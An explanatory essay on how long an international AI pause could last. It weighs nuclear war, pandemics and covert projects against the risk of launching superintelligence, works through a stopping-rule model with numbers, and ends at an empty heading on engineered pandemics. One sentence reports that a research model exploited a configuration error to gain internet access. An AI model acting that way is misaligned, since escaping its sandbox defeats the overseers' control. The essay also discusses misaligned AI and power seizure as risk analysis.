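# How long an AI pause could last: nuclear war, pandemics and secret projects as reasons to resume

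## What a pause is, and why its end is in question

An AI pause is an internationally enforced stop or cap, of any length, on the development of more capable AI. People who campaign for one want it in place before anybody builds superintelligence, meaning AI that far outperforms the best human experts at nearly every cognitive task. Many of them expect the pause to end eventually but disagree about when. The timing is difficult partly because waiting is dangerous too. A nuclear war or a pandemic could strike during the pause, or a covert project (a secret programme that develops advanced AI in breach of the pause) could reach superintelligence first.

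A pause would mainly stop scaling, which means making AI more capable by training it with more computing power, more data and better algorithms. Scaling has brought fast progress. Dario Amodei, chief executive of Anthropic, writes in *Policy on the AI Exponential* that in only four years, models went from barely writing a coherent line of code to writing most of the code at the major AI companies, including Anthropic.

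People who call for a pause mainly fear misaligned AI, which pursues goals its makers did not intend. Training sets the billions of numbers that govern a model's behaviour, and engineers cannot then write a chosen goal into those numbers by hand. A superintelligence with the wrong goals could cause an existential catastrophe, meaning human extinction or the permanent loss of most of humanity's future potential.

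### What a pause would forbid and permit

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) presents a full draft treaty written by researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that has long warned about superintelligence. Under the treaty, a coalition led by the United States and China would limit the computing used to train a model, measured in FLOP, the total number of arithmetic operations in a training run. It would prohibit runs above 10²⁴ FLOP, require approval and monitoring for runs between 10²² and 10²⁴, and leave smaller runs unrestricted.

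Scher and colleagues set these limits low because, they say, nobody knows at what scale models become dangerous. DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model from early 2025, took about 4 × 10²⁴ operations to train, which the draft would not allow. Better algorithms and data also make it possible each year to get more capability from the same number of operations, so the draft bans research that advances towards superintelligence or would make the agreement harder to verify. The coalition would locate existing AI chips, track new ones as they leave the factory, and check what their owners use them for.

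People could go on using current AI during a pause. Scher and colleagues concede that a pause would still sacrifice future beneficial AI and the American technological lead, impose costs on industry and financial markets, and create some new openings for authoritarian abuse.

The word "internationally" matters in the definition because a pause by only some countries could be short. By their estimate, if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company might catch up in about six months. If China joined but nobody enforced the rules elsewhere, the next developer would probably catch up within a couple of years.

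A slowdown is milder than a pause. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) asks companies to take enough time to align and safeguard their models, and says explicitly that this does not mean halting training. Some proposals fall between a slowdown and a pause. One is the AI Futures Project's Plan A, a verified slowdown by the United States and China that would delay superintelligence to 2040, according to Axios's *First look*.

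### How a pause could end

A fixed-term pause ends on a date set in advance. The best-known early proposal was for a pause of this kind. In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works on catastrophic risks, published an open letter asking AI laboratories to stop training their most powerful systems for at least six months. A fixed-term pause is easier to agree to because everybody knows when it will end, but it ends whether or not researchers have made AI any safer.

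A conditional pause ends when somebody shows that going ahead is safe. The draft treaty, for example, is meant to hold off superintelligence until developers can build it safely, which Scher and colleagues say could take decades. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, has suggested a version for companies, in which developers agree on common capability limits and stay below them until they reach a concrete milestone in their ability to understand and monitor AI. Philippe Fauchet (2026), in *The AI race needs global rules, not voluntary promises*, welcomes the suggestion but thinks it will fail without a global agreement, because anyone who ignores voluntary limits gains an advantage. Any conditional pause needs a safety test and someone to judge whether it has been passed. Governments under pressure may declare a vague test passed, while a test that is too strict would make the pause permanent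 in practice.

An indefinite pause has no set end date or condition for ending, but it need not be permanent. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, whose book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025) argues for a global ban, propose a treaty of unlimited duration. Yet the philosopher Nick Bostrom observes in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026) that they seem to favour building superintelligence eventually, after a presumably very long delay and with the help of genetically engineered geniuses. Even they would therefore have to decide when to end the pause.

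### Where things stand in December 2026

No pause is in force. On 6 December Amodei wrote that the United States should pause only as part of a global move that included China. He called the chances of China joining "very low" but added that "we should try", according to AsiaOne's *Anthropic CEO says US should only pause AI development if China does* (2026). Two days later Beijing called for global regulation to make AI safe, as Asharq Al-Awsat reported in *China Says Supports Global Framework to Ensure AI Safety* (2026), but supporting regulation does not commit China to a pause.

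It is hard to tell how far Amodei has moved. In an essay a week earlier, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), he called stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable", because authoritarian states might build AI first, AI has great benefits, and he believes companies can build it safely. Even in his December post, he thought a global slowdown was more realistic, in which export controls and security measures constrain China from outside while the Chinese Communist Party limits AI at home because it sees AI as a threat to itself.

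Individual companies have stopped or delayed work for short periods. OpenAI halted training of its most capable models after a research model exploited a configuration error in September and gained limited internet access, but it had resumed training by late October, as The Jakarta Post reported in *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). Anthropic delayed training its next model by at least six weeks, to January 2027, and says it will wait longer if its safety work lags. It will also wait 14 days before using a new model to help build the next one. Its CEO, Dario Amodei, had recommended 60 to 90 days. The Straits Times, in *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI improving* (2026), attributed the shorter wait to pressure from competition and investors. A company can reverse such decisions at any time, and they do not bind its rivals.

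There is also political pressure for something stronger. In July 2026, 1,386 employees of leading AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), which asks the American government to support an international effort to build the tools for a deliberate slowdown, which the signatories wrote that the world does not yet have. In September, world leaders at the United Nations called for reining in the AI race. Anthony Aguirre welcomed the calls on behalf of the Future of Life Institute in *Statement* (2026) and asked for practical solutions.

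### Background risk and transition risk

Bostrom compares humanity's choice to that of a patient with advanced heart disease. Bypass surgery could cure him, but he might die on the operating table. Without surgery, his risk of dying is small on any given day but accumulates over time. If he postpones the operation in the hope of a more skilful surgeon or a safer method, he risks a heart attack while he waits.

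The patient faces two dangers. One grows with every day he waits. The other comes all at once, on the day of the operation, and its size depends on how well the surgeons have prepared. In *Superintelligence* (2014), Bostrom called the first kind a state risk and the second a step risk. Toby Ord, another philosopher, called the second kind a transition risk in *The Precipice* (2020).

Background risk is the yearly chance of an existential catastrophe from causes other than the launch of superintelligence, and humanity faces it for as long as it delays the launch. Transition risk is the one-off chance that launching superintelligence itself causes an existential catastrophe. A background risk of one in a thousand per year (a figure chosen only for illustration) would add up to about 5% over fifty years and nearly 10% over a century.

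The comparison with surgery can mislead. Bostrom's patient has months to live, so he cannot put the operation off for long. That urgency comes largely from the roughly 170,000 ordinary deaths each day, which Bostrom counts against delay. Background risk, in the narrower sense, includes only catastrophes that would end humanity or ruin its future. By that measure, humanity may be more like a patient with centuries left, who can take much more care in choosing a surgeon.

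Another problem is consent: a commenter on the LessWrong post of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* objected that the analysis leaves out what the patient wants. People care about their children's happiness, about the world not ending, and about living in a world they can understand, and a count of healthy years of life doesn't measure these things. The objection is more about who should decide and what should count than about the difference between the two risks, which exists no matter who decides.

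### The argument that waiting must stop paying

The case for ending a pause at some point goes roughly like this:

1. Waiting lowers transition risk, because researchers use the time to make superintelligence safer.
2. Waiting exposes humanity to background risk for longer.
3. Waiting gives covert projects more time to succeed.
4. A well-aligned superintelligence would sharply reduce both background risk and the danger from covert projects.
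5. So at some point further waiting does more harm than good.

Each of the four premises has its critics, though some of them dispute only the size of the effect.

Whether waiting lowers transition risk depends on what researchers can do with the time. Amodei thinks a pause made little sense in 2023, when models were so weak that studying their alignment was like studying human psychology through experiments on bacteria. In his September essay, he argues that with the models of 2026, an extra year or two could greatly reduce the danger. If he is right, safety research needs capable models to study, and during a long pause that holds models at one level, researchers might eventually learn all they can from them. Supporters of a longer pause answer that the field is a long way from that point. Scher and colleagues describe alignment research as nascent and want to wait for as long as it takes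 to solve the critical problems. Bostrom warns that a badly implemented pause could do more harm than good, in which case waiting would not lower the risk.

Hardly anyone denies that background risk exists, but people disagree about how large it is and whether it is rising or falling. Bostrom expects it to rise as powerful technologies other than AI emerge. However, a nuclear war or a pandemic could kill an enormous number of people without ending humanity's prospects, in which case it would not count as an existential catastrophe. Scher and colleagues say humanity could probably survive the wars and engineered diseases that AI might help to cause. If the same is true of wars and diseases with other causes, background risk is real but gives less reason to end a pause than it first appears to.

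The worry about secret projects depends on comparing them with a sanctioned launch, in which superintelligence is created openly and under the rules that end the pause. A secret team would probably have fewer outsiders checking its work and more reason to hurry, which would make its launch more dangerous. Scher and colleagues believe their proposed agreement would be technically sufficient to prevent superintelligence if governments adopted it today, but that advances in AI or in the methods of developing it could weaken the agreement. This gives some support to the idea that a secret project could succeed during a long pause, since an agreement that works in its fifth year may no longer stop every such project in its thirtieth.

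Bostrom imagines superintelligence making the world safer by helping governments to avoid war and counter new bioweapons, and Amodei expects well-directed AI to be among the best defences against AI that others build carelessly or use maliciously. But how safe it makes the world depends heavily on who controls it. Scher and colleagues list several dangers of AI that remains an obedient tool, including weapons that tempt a state to strike first and surveillance that lets a small group take extreme power. A government with an obedient superintelligence might shut down every covert project in the world and then rule permanently over everyone else, which could itself be a permanent loss of most of humanity's potential.

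Even if all four premises hold, the conclusion needs a further step, which is usually left unstated. Transition risk cannot fall below zero, so each extra year of pause must eventually reduce it by less. If background risk and the danger from covert projects stay above some minimum, a year must come in which waiting adds more risk than it removes. But if those two dangers also shrink towards zero, for example because states disarm or inspectors get better at finding hidden chips, that year may never come. The premises also don't determine when it would come. Someone who accepts all of them could consistently want a pause of five years or of two hundred, depending on how quickly safety research reduces transition risk and how much risk each year of waiting adds.

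## When further waiting stops improving the odds

In 2021 Damon Binder published a model that calculates when to launch superintelligence from the speed of safety research and the size of background risk. Bostrom calls it minimalist. The launch date is its only decision, and the sole goal is to maximize the chance that humanity survives with an aligned superintelligence. Because the model has so few parts, it is easy to see which assumption each conclusion depends on.

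### The stopping rule

Before developers launch superintelligence, humanity faces background risk at a hazard rate λ (lambda), which is the chance per year of a catastrophe, given that none has happened yet. If developers launch at time T, the launch causes extinction with probability r(T), the transition risk. Otherwise it succeeds and permanently ends background risk. Binder also assumes that anyone who tries to build superintelligence manages to build it, but this matters little because people would face the same choice again after a harmless failure.

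Let S(T) be the probability that humanity survives until T without launching. Each year, background risk removes a fraction λ of whatever chance is left. With a constant λ, that gives S(T) = e^(−λT). Humanity has to survive until T and then launch safely, so its overall chance of success is

P(T) = S(T) × (1 − r(T))

Waiting slightly longer changes P in two ways. Survival becomes less likely, which costs λ × S × (1 − r) per year. Transition risk falls, which gains S × (−r′), where r′ is the yearly change in r and is negative while research makes progress. S appears in both terms and cancels. Waiting therefore improves the odds as long as

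−r′ > λ(1 − r)

The left side is the yearly fall in transition risk, and the right side is background risk multiplied by the chance that a launch today would succeed. We multiply by that chance because a catastrophe next year can only take away what humanity could have had by launching now. If a launch today would almost certainly fail, there is little to lose by waiting.

A date requires one more assumption, about how transition risk falls. Suppose it starts at r0 and shrinks at a constant proportional rate k, so that r(T) = r0·e^(−kT). Then −r′ equals kr, and the condition for waiting becomes r > λ/(k + λ). The risk worth accepting at launch, and the wait needed to reach it, are

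r* = λ/(k + λ)

T* = ln(r0/r*)/k

If the risk of launching today (r0) is already below the risk worth accepting at the end of a wait (r*), it is best to launch at once. r0 affects how long to wait but does not change r*.

### One case worked through

If the background risk is 0.1% a year, and the transition risk is 50% today and shrinks at 10% a year, waiting stops improving the odds once the transition risk falls to 0.001/0.101, or about 1%. That takes ln(0.5/0.0099)/0.1, or about 39 years.

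| Years of waiting | Chance of surviving the wait | Transition risk at launch | Overall chance of success |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 50% | 50% |
| 10 | 99.0% | 18.4% | 80.8% |
| 20 | 98.0% | 6.8% | 91.4% |
| 39 | 96.2% | 1.0% | 95.2% |
| 60 | 94.2% | 0.1% | 94.1% |
| 100 | 90.5% | under 0.01% | 90.5% |

The first year of waiting cuts transition risk by almost five percentage points and adds about a twentieth of a point from other risks. By year 39, another year cuts transition risk by a tenth of a point and still adds about a twentieth from other risks.

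The curve is quite flat near its peak, so a launch after 30 or 50 years does only about half a point worse than the best date. Launching much too early is worse than launching much too late, since a launch after 20 years does nearly four points worse than the best date and one after 60 years does about one point worse. A planner who is unsure of the right date should therefore lean towards waiting, provided that background risk is about 0.1% a year. If it were 1% a year, waiting 39 years would do nearly ten points worse than the best date for that level of risk.

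Nobody has measured k, the rate at which transition risk shrinks. Very fast progress makes the wait short because the work is soon done, but very slow progress can also make it short because waiting reduces the risk so little. If transition risk shrank at only 0.1% a year, the same rate as background risk, r* would be 50%, and the formula would favour launching immediately even at that level of risk. Many people who think alignment research is close to hopeless would draw the opposite conclusion and never launch.

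### Why never launching comes last, and when it does not

In Binder's model, never launching superintelligence is the worst choice if background risk always stays above some positive floor, λmin. The chance of surviving until time T is then at most e^(−λmin·T), which shrinks towards zero as T grows, so a civilisation that never launches is certain to be destroyed eventually. A launch at time T succeeds with probability S(T)(1 − r(T)), where S(T) is the chance of surviving until T and r(T) is the chance that the launch fails. This probability is above zero unless failure is certain, so even a very dangerous launch gives better odds than never launching.

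The floor on annual risk, λmin, also limits how long waiting can be worthwhile. Launching today succeeds with probability 1 − r0, while launching at T succeeds with probability at most e^(−λmin·T), even if safety research has made the launch perfectly safe by then. Any wait longer than ln(1/(1 − r0))/λmin therefore has a lower chance of success than launching now. With a floor of 0.1% a year, that limit is about 690 years if a launch today would fail half the time, and about 105 years if it would fail one time in ten.

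Background risk always has a floor, because asteroids and volcanoes will not go away by themselves, but that floor is very low. Philip Trammell and Leopold Aschenbrenner's *Existential Risk and Growth* (2024), an economics paper, cites an estimate by Snyder-Beattie and colleagues that puts the natural extinction risk below one in 870,000 per year. At that rate, humanity would have an even chance of lasting another 600,000 years. The proof still holds, but a risk this low is no reason to hurry. The best wait in the worked case would lengthen only from 39 years to about 107, despite an 870-fold drop in background risk, because T* depends on the logarithm of λ.

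The proof fails if background risk falls towards zero fast enough that the total hazard, the sum of λ over all future years, is finite. If that total is Λ, humanity survives indefinitely with probability e^(−Λ), which is above zero. A rate that falls in proportion to 1/t, where t is time, is not quite fast enough, as Trammell and Aschenbrenner point out, because the total still grows without limit. But it can grow very slowly. If λ starts at 0.1% a year and falls to half that after one century, a third after two, and so on, humanity still has a 63% chance of surviving 10,000 years.

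If the total background hazard over all future time is finite, never launching gives the best odds of survival when transition risk on every possible launch date exceeds the chance of a background catastrophe after that date. Suppose background risk starts at 0.1% a year and falls by 2% each year. The total hazard is then about 5%, and humanity has about a 95.1% chance of surviving without superintelligence. Suppose also that research can never bring transition risk below 2%, because some danger remains that no test can detect. Launching on the best date, about 49 years away, then gives a 94.6% chance of survival, which is worse than never launching. If research could instead reduce transition risk toward zero at the earlier rate of 10% a year, launching after about 49 years would give a 96.6% chance and would be the better choice.

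The case for an indefinite pause is stronger if people can make the world steadily safer without superintelligence and can't make superintelligence as safe as they would like. The case also requires counting long survival without superintelligence as a success, which Binder's goal does not. Someone who thinks a future without superintelligence would be much poorer than one with it would accept a higher risk in the transition to it.

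Binder's model also assigns no value to life before the launch. Bostrom's model does, and in it never launching can be best even under constant background risk, if the launch is extremely dangerous and safety research is making almost no progress. People who live out ordinary lives have gained something, whatever happens to humanity later, so a one-in-a-thousand chance of success looks much less attractive when launching puts those lives at risk.

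### Progress in bursts, and unequal successes

Safety research is unlikely to lower risk by the same proportion each year. Bostrom expects moderate progress until a full system exists, then a burst of progress lasting weeks or months once researchers can study that system. He expects this to be followed by about a year of fairly fast progress, several slower years, and then a long stretch with very little.

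The stopping rule only compares launching now with launching slightly later. Suppose transition risk is stuck at 20% for thirty years and then drops to 2% when somebody finds a better method. The rule favours launching throughout those thirty years because the risk isn't falling, but a planner who waited for the better method would have a 95% chance of success instead of 80%. Binder acknowledges that the rule is only valid locally. To use it properly, a planner has to forecast the whole path of safety research, including breakthroughs, and could easily be tempted to keep forecasting a breakthrough that never arrives.

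The model also assumes that a successful launch ends background risk and that all successes are equally good. Both assumptions can be relaxed by giving success a value V(T), which may depend on the date. Waiting then pays as long as

−r′/(1 − r) + V′/V > λ

where V′ is the yearly change in V. If an aligned superintelligence left humanity with, say, a 20% chance of being destroyed later by something else, V would be lower by the same proportion on every date. The best launch date would stay the same, and only the comparison with never launching would change.

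The calculation changes if waiting affects V, the expected value of success. With a background risk of 0.1% a year, a 0.1% annual improvement in V would be enough to justify more waiting, even after safety research had stopped making progress. *Beyond Existential Risk* gives some reasons to take this possibility seriously. It argues against sorting futures into good and bad ones, partly because different groups may divide up the resources of the future, and it suggests that this century could lock in values and institutions indefinitely. If so, it matters a great deal who holds power when superintelligence arrives, and a pause might give people time to arrange that better. But if governments became more repressive during the pause, V would fall and the best date to resume would move closer.

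Binder leaves out failures worse than extinction, such as a future full of suffering. If a failed launch were as far below extinction in value as a success is above it, each unit of transition risk would count double. The risk worth accepting would then halve, and the wait in the worked case would grow by ln(2)/0.1, or about seven years, to 46.

### Why a threatened government would launch sooner

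So far λ has meant the risk to humanity as a whole. But the people deciding may care more about their own survival, or that of their country and its ideals, than about humanity's. A nuclear war that destroyed one country would be a total loss to its government even if most of the world recovered. Binder points out that such a government would put a higher λ into the same formula and so accept a more dangerous launch.

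Suppose a government thinks it has a 1% chance of being destroyed each year, and transition risk shrinks at 10% a year as before. The government would launch after 17 years, at a transition risk of about 9%, instead of waiting 39 years for the risk to fall to 1%. Humanity as a whole faces a background risk of only 0.1% a year, so the earlier launch would lower its chance of success from about 95% to 89%. If a war made the government fear a 10% yearly chance of destruction, it would accept a 50% transition risk and launch immediately.

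Binder concludes that safety research can lead the threatened government to launch too early. Suppose transition risk stands at 12% and the government will accept at most 9%, so it waits. If researchers then publish a technique that cuts the risk to 8%, the government launches, even though humanity would have done better to wait for 1%. Binder calls this a "risk compensation effect".

This does not always make the technique harmful. The government might have launched a few years later anyway, at a risk of 9%, and secrecy would slow other researchers down. But the example shows why treaty members could disagree about when to end a pause even if they agreed on all the technical evidence. The member that felt most threatened would probably want to resume first. A credible promise to protect that country might lengthen the pause as much as better inspections would.

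### Can faster growth shorten the danger?

Economists have made a different argument against delay. Aschenbrenner (2020), in *Existential risk and growth*, suggested that humanity may be living through a "time of perils", in which it is advanced enough to destroy itself but not rich enough to be willing to spend properly on safety. In an earlier draft of the paper (2019), the hazard rate rises with total consumption and falls with total spending on safety. If consumption adds to risk more strongly than safety spending reduces it, a society that always devotes the same share of its resources to safety faces an ever-growing hazard.

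But the share can change. As people get richer, extra consumption matters less to them and staying alive matters more, so they shift resources towards safety. As a result, the hazard rate rises, peaks and then falls. *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023) explains that faster growth makes each year more dangerous at first but may reduce the number of dangerous years. The draft also includes a case in which catastrophe may be unavoidable because risk grows too quickly with the size of the economy and research yields too little.

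The 2024 paper by Trammell and Aschenbrenner begins with a simpler version, in which the hazard rate depends only on the level of technology. Humanity must pass through every level, so moving faster means spending less time at each dangerous one. Stopping permanently at any level that carries some risk makes catastrophe certain eventually, which is also why never launching is the worst option in Binder's model.

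They then add a planner who can give up consumption for safety. In their simulation, the hazard rate is about 0.1% a year today and starts to fall in about 25 years, and humanity has about a 65% chance of long-term survival. Jumping ten years ahead in all technology would raise that chance by about 0.7 percentage points.

By the same method, holding all technology at today's level for ten years would add ten years of 0.1% annual risk and lower the chance of survival by roughly 0.65 points. In the worked case above, ten years of safety research cut transition risk from 50% to 18%. Even if the research were only a tenth as effective, a ten-year delay would still raise the chance of survival overall.

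An AI pause would also leave most technology alone. Trammell and Aschenbrenner's main result is about speeding up all technology together, and they say that supporting vaccines while discouraging work that makes pathogens easier to engineer may well do more good than changing the pace of all research. Ord's *On the value of advancing progress* (2024) similarly suggests favouring some kinds of progress over others. He argues that the value of speeding up progress in general depends on whether it also brings forward humanity's end, and that nobody knows enough about that.

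Most of the danger from superintelligence comes from the transition to it. For risks of this kind, Trammell and Aschenbrenner find that speed can help, harm or make no difference. If doubling the pace of development doubles the yearly risk, the total risk stays the same, because humanity gets through the dangerous period in half the time. If it quadruples the yearly risk, perhaps because people skip tests when they hurry, the total doubles. Speed is more likely to help if a planner responds well to danger, but even then it may not. If all the risk comes from developing new technology, stopping completely is safest.

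Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2025), in a newer version of *Existential Risk and Growth*, conclude that the growth rate with the lowest total risk is typically positive and may easily be high. In a passage that 2PM's *Strategy* (2026) reproduces, they accept that faster growth can increase transition risk enough to put an upper limit on the safest rate. But that rate stays above zero as long as existing technology poses any risk. This is an argument against stopping all progress forever, but a much weaker argument against stopping one technology for a few decades while medicine, energy and the rest of the economy carry on.

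It is also uncertain whether wealth makes the world safer. The philosopher David Thorstad, who wrote *High risk, low reward*, considers Aschenbrenner's model the best argument that the time of perils will pass. But according to a *Summary* of his paper, he objects that the model attributes existential risk to consumption, when new technology is the more plausible cause. Rich people buying fewer goods would do little to stop somebody from designing a pathogen. Trammell and Aschenbrenner believe their revised model, which ties risk to technology, withstands this criticism.

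The revised model's strongest results assume a single planner who balances safety against consumption correctly, but the paper cites work by Shulman and Thornley arguing that actual policy falls far short of this. Rival states also have a reason to hold out, because each bears the full burden of its own restraint while everyone shares the benefits. Even if wealth made them all more willing to spend on safety, each could still wait for another to go first.

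If the economists are right that wealth will eventually drive the hazard rate towards zero, their argument may also support an indefinite pause. Under those conditions the total hazard is finite, so humanity could survive for the long term if it kept growing richer and safer without superintelligence. The simulation's 65% chance of survival is only a rough guide, because its measure of technology covers everything, including AI. At those odds, never launching would be better than launching today if transition risk were above 35%, but a later and safer launch could still be better than both.

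## How likely nuclear war and pandemics are

The worked case above used a background risk of 0.1% a year only as an illustration. Nobody can measure the real figure, because no existential catastrophe has happened yet. Researchers can instead estimate how often a war or pandemic would kill a large share of humanity, and how often such a disaster would be permanent. Forecasters give fairly similar estimates of how often disasters would strike but disagree much more about how often one would end humanity, and that disagreement accounts for most of the uncertainty about λ.

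Published estimates usually cover a century or so, while the formula needs a yearly rate. If λ stays constant, humanity gets through a century with probability e^(−100λ). This must equal 1 − p, where p is the chance of catastrophe over the century, so

λ = −ln(1 − p)/100

Ord, for example, put the chance of an existential catastrophe from an engineered pandemic in the century after 2020 at about 3.3%. The annual rate λ is then −ln(0.967)/100, or about 0.034%. For chances this small, dividing the 3.3% by 100 gives nearly the same answer. If an estimate covers a different period, the number of years in that period replaces the 100.

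### How often a nuclear war might happen

Nobody has used a nuclear weapon in war since 1945, but 81 years is too short a record to estimate the yearly risk precisely. By a statistical rule of thumb called the rule of three, if an event has not happened in n years, its yearly chance is probably no higher than 3/n. For nuclear use, that limit is about 3.7%, which is very high. The record is consistent with a yearly chance of 1%, which would give a 44% chance of 81 years without nuclear use, and with one of 0.1%, which would give a 92% chance.

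In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute asked 169 people to estimate the risk of nuclear catastrophe and other dangers in its Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament. About half were superforecasters, who have a strong record of predicting world events over short periods, and the rest were experts of various kinds. They disagreed about which past events should count toward the base rate for nuclear catastrophe. The tournament defined a catastrophe as the death of more than a tenth of humanity within five years. Hiroshima and Nagasaki fell far short of that, so most participants started from a base rate of zero. Others counted one or two hostile uses of nuclear weapons in 77 years. One team noted that this choice alone could change an estimate tenfold or more.

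Near misses give forecasters more data, but using them requires more guessing. On a podcast of the Future of Life Institute, Seth Baum and Robert de Neufville discussed their report on 60 historical incidents that could have escalated to nuclear war. Sixty incidents in about 75 years is about 0.8 a year. If each had a one-in-a-thousand chance of ending in war, the risk would be 0.08% a year, and if each had a one-in-a-hundred chance, it would be 0.8%. Researchers can count the incidents that governments have declassified, but they have to guess how likely it was that the Cuban missile crisis, for example, would have led to nuclear war. Tournament participants who worried most about nuclear war tended to give near misses more weight.

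In *Can Humanity Achieve a Century of Nuclear Peace?* (2024), the largest survey of nuclear experts so far, Williams, Karger and colleagues asked 110 experts and 41 superforecasters how likely nuclear weapons were to kill more than 10 million people within a five-year period by 2045. The median expert answered 5%, or about 0.24% a year over the 21 years from the survey to 2045, and the median superforecaster answered 1%, or about 0.05% a year. The experts disagreed a lot, with the middle half of their answers ranging from 1% to 18.5%, or from 0.05% to nearly 1% a year. According to Harvard Kennedy School's *Risk of large-scale nuclear war* (2025), Alexander Sorg presented an article version with the same two medians in October 2025.

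Older surveys often give higher numbers, mainly because they asked about smaller events. The table lists several estimates in order of severity. Williams and colleagues calculated the yearly rates in the first two rows, and the rest come from the conversion above.

| Event | Who estimated it, and when | Chance per year |
|---|---|---|
| A nuclear attack | 79 security experts, 2005 | 2.2% |
| Nuclear weapons used in combat | 11 nuclear experts, 1997 | 0.7% |
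| More than 10 million deaths | 110 experts, 2024 | 0.24% |
| More than 10 million deaths | 41 superforecasters, 2024 | 0.05% |
| More than a tenth of humanity dies | 13 nuclear experts, 2022 | 0.11% |
| More than a tenth of humanity dies | 88 superforecasters, 2022 | 0.05% |
| Fewer than 5,000 people survive | 13 nuclear experts, 2022 | 0.007% |
| Fewer than 5,000 people survive | 88 superforecasters, 2022 | 0.001% |

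Two of these rows cannot both be right. Superforecasters in 2022 gave a nuclear disaster that killed a tenth of humanity, about 800 million people, roughly the same probability that superforecasters in 2024 gave one that killed 10 million. The smaller disaster must be more likely, probably much more likely. The two groups answered in different years and their membership differed, but the mismatch suggests that even careful forecasts of this kind could easily be off by a factor of several.

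The chance also varies from year to year. In the survey by Williams and colleagues, the median expert thought that fighting between Russia and the United States would roughly triple the risk of a catastrophe by 2045, and that a Chinese invasion of Taiwan would roughly double it. The same experts gave such an invasion a 25% chance by 2030. A constant λ averages over calm and dangerous years, so a pause that began in a dangerous decade would carry more risk than the average implies.

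### Whether a nuclear war could end humanity

A war that killed a tenth of humanity would be the deadliest event in history, but more than seven billion people would survive. In the tournament, nuclear experts' median estimates were an 8% chance of such a catastrophe by 2100 and a 0.55% chance of extinction. The superforecasters' medians were 4% and 0.074%. Dividing the medians suggests, roughly, that the experts expect about one in 15 such catastrophes to end in extinction, and the superforecasters about one in 54.

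Nuclear bombs alone could hardly kill everyone. According to the Forecasting Research Institute, the forecasters pointed out that a war between great powers would mostly hit the Northern Hemisphere, and that some people live in places nobody would bother to bomb, such as Arctic tundra and isolated Pacific islands. Extinction would probably require a nuclear winter, in which smoke from burning cities rises high into the atmosphere, blocks sunlight for years and ruins harvests around the world.

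Each of those steps is open to dispute. Commanders might aim at missile silos rather than cities, and cities that were hit might not burn fiercely enough to lift soot that high. Nobody has tested the climate models, which rely partly on volcanic eruptions as a stand-in for burning cities, and their results depend on how many weapons explode, where and in what season. Some tournament participants thought that even a war between India and Pakistan could cause a catastrophic winter, while others doubted that a global war would. Several distrusted the research because many of the scientists behind it have campaigned for arms control, although one team remarked that frightening results might have led the scientists to campaign.

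The Forecasting Research Institute thinks this dispute may explain why experts and superforecasters differed by a factor of two on the risk of catastrophe but by more than seven on the risk of extinction. A gap like that would be expected if the two groups roughly agreed on the chance of war but disagreed about its effect on the climate. Other authors' estimates vary even more. Those the institute collected for the risk of extinction or similar ruin from nuclear war over roughly a century range from 0.005% to 1.58%, a 300-fold difference.

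A nuclear war could also do permanent damage without causing extinction. The survivors might never rebuild an advanced civilisation, or might build a much worse one. Ord's definition includes these outcomes, unlike the tournament's. Yet his figure for nuclear war is only 0.1% for the century, close to the superforecasters' figure for extinction alone. Ord apparently believes that survivors would nearly always recover, in which case including unrecoverable collapse need not raise the figure much.

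The tournament also asked about 2030 and 2050. The forecasts imply a fairly level yearly chance of a nuclear catastrophe throughout. But the superforecasters' yearly chance of nuclear extinction is about ten times higher in the second half of the century than before 2030, and the experts' rises more than threefold. They may have expected arsenals to grow or new weapons to make wars deadlier, or they may have found it hard to scale very small probabilities to different lengths of time. If the rise is real, the later decades of a long pause would be more dangerous than the early ones.

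### Natural pandemics

Pandemics have struck often enough for researchers to study their frequency directly. *Intensity and frequency of extreme novel epidemics* (Marani, Katul and colleagues, 2021) assembles a global record of large epidemics over four centuries. It defines an epidemic's intensity as the number of deaths divided by the world's population and by the epidemic's duration, and estimates how likely an epidemic of a given intensity is in any year.

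The influenza of 1918 to 1920 is the most intense epidemic in Marani and his co-authors' record. They estimate that one like it would now occur once in 400 years on average, or 0.25% a year, with a 95% confidence interval of 332 to 489 years. In a conference summary of the same research, Marani and colleagues put the yearly chance between 0.27% and 1.75% at different times since 1600, so the present is about as safe as any period they studied. A pandemic with the impact of COVID-19 is much more likely, at about 2% a year according to Duke-NUS's *Large pandemics are statistically more likely than we thought*.

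*Pandemic risk*, a study of expected losses, cites a somewhat higher estimate from an insurance industry model, which puts the chance of an influenza outbreak on the scale of 1918 at 0.5% to 1.0% a year. The study bases its own estimate on six influenza pandemics since the 1700s that killed much smaller shares of humanity, between 0.03% and 0.08%. *Global health 2050* counts at least four influenza pandemics and two global coronavirus outbreaks between 1918 and COVID-19, all far less deadly than COVID-19.

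None of these events came close to ending humanity, so researchers have to extend the curve beyond the data to estimate how likely worse ones are. The curve that Marani and colleagues found falls slowly, so doubling the intensity reduces the probability less than one might expect. In the conference summary, they estimated that a pandemic killing most of the world's population would now occur on average more than once every 12,000 years, even if a vaccine or treatment begins to reach people within a year. That would be a probability of at least 0.008% a year, or 0.8% a century.

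By comparison, Ord gives natural pandemics a 0.01% chance of causing an existential catastrophe in a century, and the tournament's superforecasters gave them a 0.0018% chance of causing extinction by 2100. Part of the gap comes from the different outcomes being estimated, since a disease could kill most people and still leave a billion or more alive. The rest probably comes from how far one trusts the curve. An epidemic that killed a few percent of humanity is weak evidence about one that would kill more than half, because a disease that deadly would change how people behave and how hard governments try to stop it.

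Researchers also disagree about whether the risk of pandemics is rising. Marani and his co-authors calculate that environmental change, which brings people into contact with more animal diseases, could raise the yearly chance of extreme epidemics up to threefold in the coming decades. Most tournament participants expected medicine to more than make up for this. Williams, who also led the nuclear survey, reports that their teams usually put the historical rate of diseases killing more than 1% of humanity within five years at 0.1% to 0.5% a year. The most common figure implies a chance of over 20% by 2100, but most participants forecast less, citing vaccines, antibiotics and better surveillance. One team added that many of the worst epidemics, such as smallpox in the Americas, happened when an old disease reached people who had never been exposed to it. Few such populations remain in a connected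 world, so a comparable disaster would need a new disease.

### Engineered pandemics

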